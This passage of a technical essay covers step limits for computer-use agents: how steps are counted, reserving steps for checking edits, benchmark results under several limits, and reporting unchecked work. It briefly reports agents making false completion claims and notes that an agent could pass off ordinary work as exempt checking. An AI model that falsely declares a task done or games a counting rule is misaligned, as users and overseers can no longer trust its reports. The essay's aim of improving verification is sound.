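Anyone who tunes an agent to a step limit will therefore tend to favour code and limit how often the agent looks at the screen. The way steps are counted also affects claims about efficiency. Song and colleagues report that CoAct-1 averaged 10.15 steps per solved task, compared with 15.22 for GTA-1, an agent that works through the GUI. If they counted each CoAct-1 coding session as one step, part of that gap comes from the counting method.

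Designers sometimes tell the agent how its steps are counted. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes two prompts for agents that operate apps through code. In the first, a whole block of code counts as one step, and the prompt advises the agent to pack several operations into each block. In the second, every call to an app counts as one unit, so packing calls together doesn't reduce the total. The first rule gives an agent a reason to put several edits into one program without checking between them.

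CoAct-1 also allows 20 coding rounds per call, but it limits a whole task to 375 steps, based on 15 orchestrator rounds of up to 25 GUI actions each. Song and colleagues report that every run stopped before 150 steps.

The orchestrator's 15-round limit is the tighter limit on checking. An edit and its check take two rounds, one for the Programmer and one for the Operator, so the orchestrator can get at most seven edits made and checked, and fewer if any need repair. The orchestrator's prompt mentions the Operator's 25-step limit but not the orchestrator's own limit.

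Deployed tools can also combine different kinds of limits. Docker's documentation for its agent tool describes limits on money, tokens and time, which a user can set for the whole run or for particular agents. The run stops when it reaches any one of these limits. A slow code session could therefore leave no time for a check even if the agent had plenty of steps left.

### When the code agent runs out first

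When Agent S3's code agent runs out of rounds, the label BUDGET_EXHAUSTED in its report shows why the session ended but not what state the files are in. The code agent may have spent every round looking for the right file and changed nothing, made half the changes, or made them all and run out while reading them back.

The code agent can't plan well for the step limit because its prompt mentions "a limited step budget" without giving the number, and the context for each round includes the earlier feedback but not the number of rounds left. The agent also prints the modified files and writes its checking instructions last, so a session that runs out of steps may have neither. The summariser still writes a checklist, but from an unfinished record.

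Suppose a user wants to raise every price by 5% in eight regional price lists of 50 prices each. The code agent has updated five lists when its rounds run out. The GUI agent can find out which five by reading the programs and their output, which uses no steps. It should then open the list that the code agent was working on last, because it is the most likely to be incomplete.

The GUI agent's prompt requires it to finish the job by hand, but retyping the remaining 150 prices would take at least 150 steps, more than the usual limit of 100. Calc can multiply a whole selection at once, which might reduce the work to ten steps per list, or 30 in all.

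Another call to the code agent would use one step and provide 20 new rounds, but the new session would start without the earlier feedback. If the GUI agent repeated the user's request, the code agent might raise all eight lists by 5%, and the five already finished would end up 10.25% higher. The GUI agent would have to name the three lists that still need the change.

### Three edits under three limits

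Suppose a user wants three changes to one workbook, and the GUI agent calls the code agent separately for each. Each call takes one step, as does the completion claim. Checking one edit takes six steps, three to restart the application and three to inspect the edited part. If the agent checks all three edits together, it restarts the application only once, so checking takes 12 steps instead of 18.

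| Plan | Steps used | Left of 15 | Left of 50 | Left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 4 | 11 | 46 | 96 |
| Check one edit | 10 | 5 | 40 | 90 |
| Check all three at the end | 16 | Doesn't fit | 34 | 84 |
| Check each edit in turn | 22 | Doesn't fit | 28 | 78 |

With 50 or 100 steps, the agent can carry out any of these plans. With 15, it can fully check only one edit, and it should choose the one that would do the most harm if wrong. It could instead ask the code agent to make all three changes in one call. That would save two steps, and the combined check would fit with one step left, but a longer coding session is more likely to run out of rounds.

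The table assumes that nothing else uses any steps, but in a real run the agent may spend ten steps looking for a menu it can't find. To protect the check, the agent reserves enough steps for the check, a likely repair and the completion claim, and starts no new work once only those steps remain. If a repair takes eight steps, the reserve for the combined check is 12 + 8 + 1 = 21, so the agent must start checking by step 29 of 50, or step 79 of 100. With a limit of 15, a reserve of seven would cover one check and the claim, and leave eight steps for the work.

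Reserving steps for checking can also leave part of the task undone, because the agent may stop working to check what it has done so far. This tradeoff is usually more worthwhile for a payroll sheet than for a private note.

### When to check early

The combined check uses the fewest steps if the edits are independent. If later edits build on earlier ones, delaying the check can add many steps. Suppose the code agent removes duplicate customers, copies the rest to a mailing sheet, and then splits that sheet by region. A mistake in the first edit spoils all three. Assume the check always finds the mistake, repairing each spoiled edit by clicking takes eight steps, and the agent doesn't check its repairs.

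| Plan | Steps if the first edit is right | Steps if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check the first edit at once and the others at the end | 19 | 27 |
| Check all three at the end | 16 | 40 |

The early check costs three extra steps for another restart, but it avoids 16 steps of repairs if the first edit is wrong. With probability $p$ of that error, it saves steps on average if

$$16p > 3,$$

that is, if $p$ is above about 19%. A lower probability may still justify it under a tight limit, because a 40-step route leaves only ten of 50 steps for everything else.

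The answer changes if the code agent makes the repairs and each repair counts as one step. When the first edit is wrong, checking at the end then takes 19 steps and checking early takes 20, so the early check never saves steps. This is partly due to the counting rule, since redoing three edits could take up to 60 coding rounds but would count as only three steps toward the outer limit.

### How success changes with the limit

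Han and colleagues ran VLAA-GUI on OSWorld with five models and three step limits. VLAA-GUI's code agent has a separate limit of 20 rounds, as in Agent S3.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.75% | 73.85% | 77.45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.58% | 71.00% | 74.89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.69% | 66.80% | 72.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.13% | 71.11% | 71.67% |
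| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.15% | 63.14% | 68.77% |

Sonnet 4.6 gained seven points when the step limit rose from 15 to 50, but only about half a point, or two tasks, when the limit doubled to 100. Gemini 3 Flash gained 20 points and then almost six more with the same increases. It needs more actions for the same work, so a tight limit lowers its score more.

Han and colleagues also removed one component at a time from VLAA-GUI. Besides the Completeness-Aware Planner, which contains the gate on completion claims, it has a Loop Breaker that forces a change of approach after repeated failures and a search tool that finds instructions. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, from including each component.

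| Component | Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Sonnet 4.6 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| Planner | Gemini 3 Flash | −11.3 | −2.9 | +1.4 |
| Loop Breaker | Sonnet 4.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Loop Breaker | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.2 | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| Search | Sonnet 4.6 | Positive | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Search | Gemini 3 Flash | −9.7 | +0.6 | +3.0 |

With Gemini 3 Flash and 15 steps, the planner reduced the number of successes by about 41 and cut false completion claims from 63 to 28. That trade is worthwhile only if a false claim does somewhat more harm than a success does good.

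Han and colleagues' explanation is that the extra actions use up steps needed for the task itself. A separate test on 60 tasks, with a limit of 100 steps, supports this. Adding the planner to a basic version of the agent raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3. Model calls rose even more, from 28 to at least 89 per task, because the limit doesn't count calls to the judge.

The overhead can vary, though. The full system, which also had the Loop Breaker and search, averaged only 19.7 actions, probably because those components helped the agent avoid wasted work.

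### Why these curves don't isolate checking

An agent with a higher step limit can use the extra steps for anything, including retrying a missed click, exploring another menu or recovering from a loop, none of which requires a check. The planner experiments are more relevant, but they cover all work, not just code edits.

Some of the differences, such as Sonnet 4.6's last half-point, are also small enough to be due to chance, but Gemini 3 Flash's 11-point loss is not.

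Yang and colleagues point out that most agents declare failure only when they reach the step limit. On an impossible task, this earns credit even if the agent never worked out why the task couldn't be done. OS-Symphony earned one of its successes at 100 steps this way.

*SceneActBench* (2026) tests agents on three-dimensional scenes and scores checkpoints from their runs as if the limit had been anywhere from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points across that range, and the ranking of the agents changed. Scores rose by an average of 51.3 points on camera tasks but hardly changed on tasks with jointed objects. A designer who compares two agents at a single limit may therefore choose the wrong one for another limit.

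An experimenter could run the same agent twice with the same step limit, counting checking actions toward the limit in one condition and exempting them in the other. Any difference in task performance beyond chance would show the effect of having fewer steps left for the task because of checking.

### Runs that stop with steps to spare

A limit of 15 steps clearly hurts performance, but when the limit is higher, many agents leave most of their steps unused. OS-Symphony, running on GPT-5 with a limit of 100 steps, averaged about 17 per task. Yang and colleagues found that most runs, including most of the failed ones, ended within 15 steps. They suggest encouraging agents to use the remaining steps for verification, because the agent often stopped early with high confidence.

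The scores are consistent with this. Doubling OS-Symphony's step limit from 50 to 100 raised its success rate from 63.61% to 65.84%, or about eight more tasks. In most of the remaining failures, the agent probably had steps left but did not detect a need for them.

More realistic work takes longer. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) cites evaluations in which runs took 20 to 35 steps. Under a 50-step limit, even a 35-step run would leave room for the 12-step check and the completion claim.

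Some models do run out of steps. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) compares two interfaces for agents operating a computer, with a limit of 100 steps. With CUA Driver, the comparison interface, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 148 tasks, about 41% of the roughly 360 that the published gains imply. GPT-5.4 reached it on 29, Grok 4.7 on 27 and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. With the hybrid interface, which combines code, interface structure and screenshots, Gemini's total fell to 93. Opus would easily have room for a mandatory check, but for Gemini the check could use up steps needed for the task itself.

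An agent with spare steps won't necessarily benefit from using them to check its work. In VLAA-GUI's 60-task test, the planner added about 630 actions and raised the score from 65.05% to 67.19%, or roughly one more success. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, but the result gives little reason for agents to keep checking until they run out of steps.

An agent can also use spare steps to try the whole task again. For Agent S3, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that choosing among four attempts of 50 steps each gave a success rate 4.25 percentage points higher than a single agent's. When the total number of steps was very small, splitting them was worse because no attempt had enough to finish. Separate attempts also need separate copies of the machine, which a user's own desktop usually can't provide.

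### Telling an agent what it has left

An agent can't keep steps in reserve if it doesn't know the limit. VLAA-GUI's main prompt instructs the agent never to let a run expire without a final action, but doesn't include the number of steps remaining.

Agents may behave much the same under very different limits. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a search task with a budget of 30 or 100 tool calls. Without help tracking its budget, the model averaged 13.77 searches with the smaller budget and 14.24 with the larger, and its accuracy barely changed. Making agents aware of the budget improved their results, mainly because they used each call better. OS-Symphony's short runs seem to follow a similar pattern, although search tasks differ from desktop work.

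*Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (2026) applies the idea to computer-use agents. Before every step, the agent receives a short reminder of the current step number, the hard limit and the steps remaining. The wording becomes more urgent as the run goes on. This adds a few tokens per step but no extra model calls.

The timing of a warning meant to protect a check should depend on the number of steps the check needs, not on a percentage of the limit. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the system reports the remaining budget after each tenth is used and sends a "FINISH NOW" instruction when nine tenths are gone. For a desktop agent with a limit of 100 steps, that instruction would leave ten steps, enough for one six-step check and the completion claim. It would leave five steps with a limit of 50 and only one with a limit of 15.

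Agents also need to estimate how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, at each stage of a task, a lower and an upper bound on how much more budget they would need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. More capable agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness. The researchers found that training could improve this awareness.

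In the three-edit example with a limit of 15, such an estimate would let the agent see the problem after the first edit. It would have 14 steps left, but two more edits, the combined check and the completion claim need at least 15. The agent could still combine the last two edits, choose a smaller check or ask for a higher limit.

A designer could instead exempt required checks from the limit. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) does something similar for agents that ask users questions. The agent has a fixed number of optional questions, but steps that the policy requires, such as confirming a serious action, don't count toward that number. If screen checks worked the same way, an agent would have no reason to skip one to save steps. The exemption would need its own cap, perhaps 12 steps, and should cover only actions such as reopening and scrolling. Otherwise an agent could count ordinary work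 as checking.

### Reporting an unchecked edit

Sometimes the agent will still run out of steps. *W&D* (2026) describes a research agent that must give its best answer when it reaches the turn limit. A tentative answer to a question can still be useful, but a computer-use agent shouldn't declare a task done just because it has run out of steps, since the user will take that to mean the file is ready.

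"Fail" is misleading too, because the edit may be correct. Agents need a way to report that they have made a change but haven't checked it. For the customer list, a useful report would be: "I made all three changes and confirmed on screen that the duplicates are gone. I ran out of steps before opening the mailing sheet. Please check that it has 212 names and that the regional sheets add up to the same number."

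This gives the user something specific to check. The agent should also report any backup copy and whether it read the file back or only looked at the open document. If the next action would be hard to undo, such as emailing the list, the agent should leave it for the user.

The system can produce such a report even if the agent has no steps left. Agent S3 already summarises a code session that runs out of rounds, and a similar model call could summarise the whole run when it reaches the overall step limit, without using a step. Many runs can need such a report when the limit is tight. In VLAA-GUI's 15-step test with Gemini 3 Flash and the planner, about 176 of the 204 failed runs ended without a false claim of success, many presumably because they ran out of steps.
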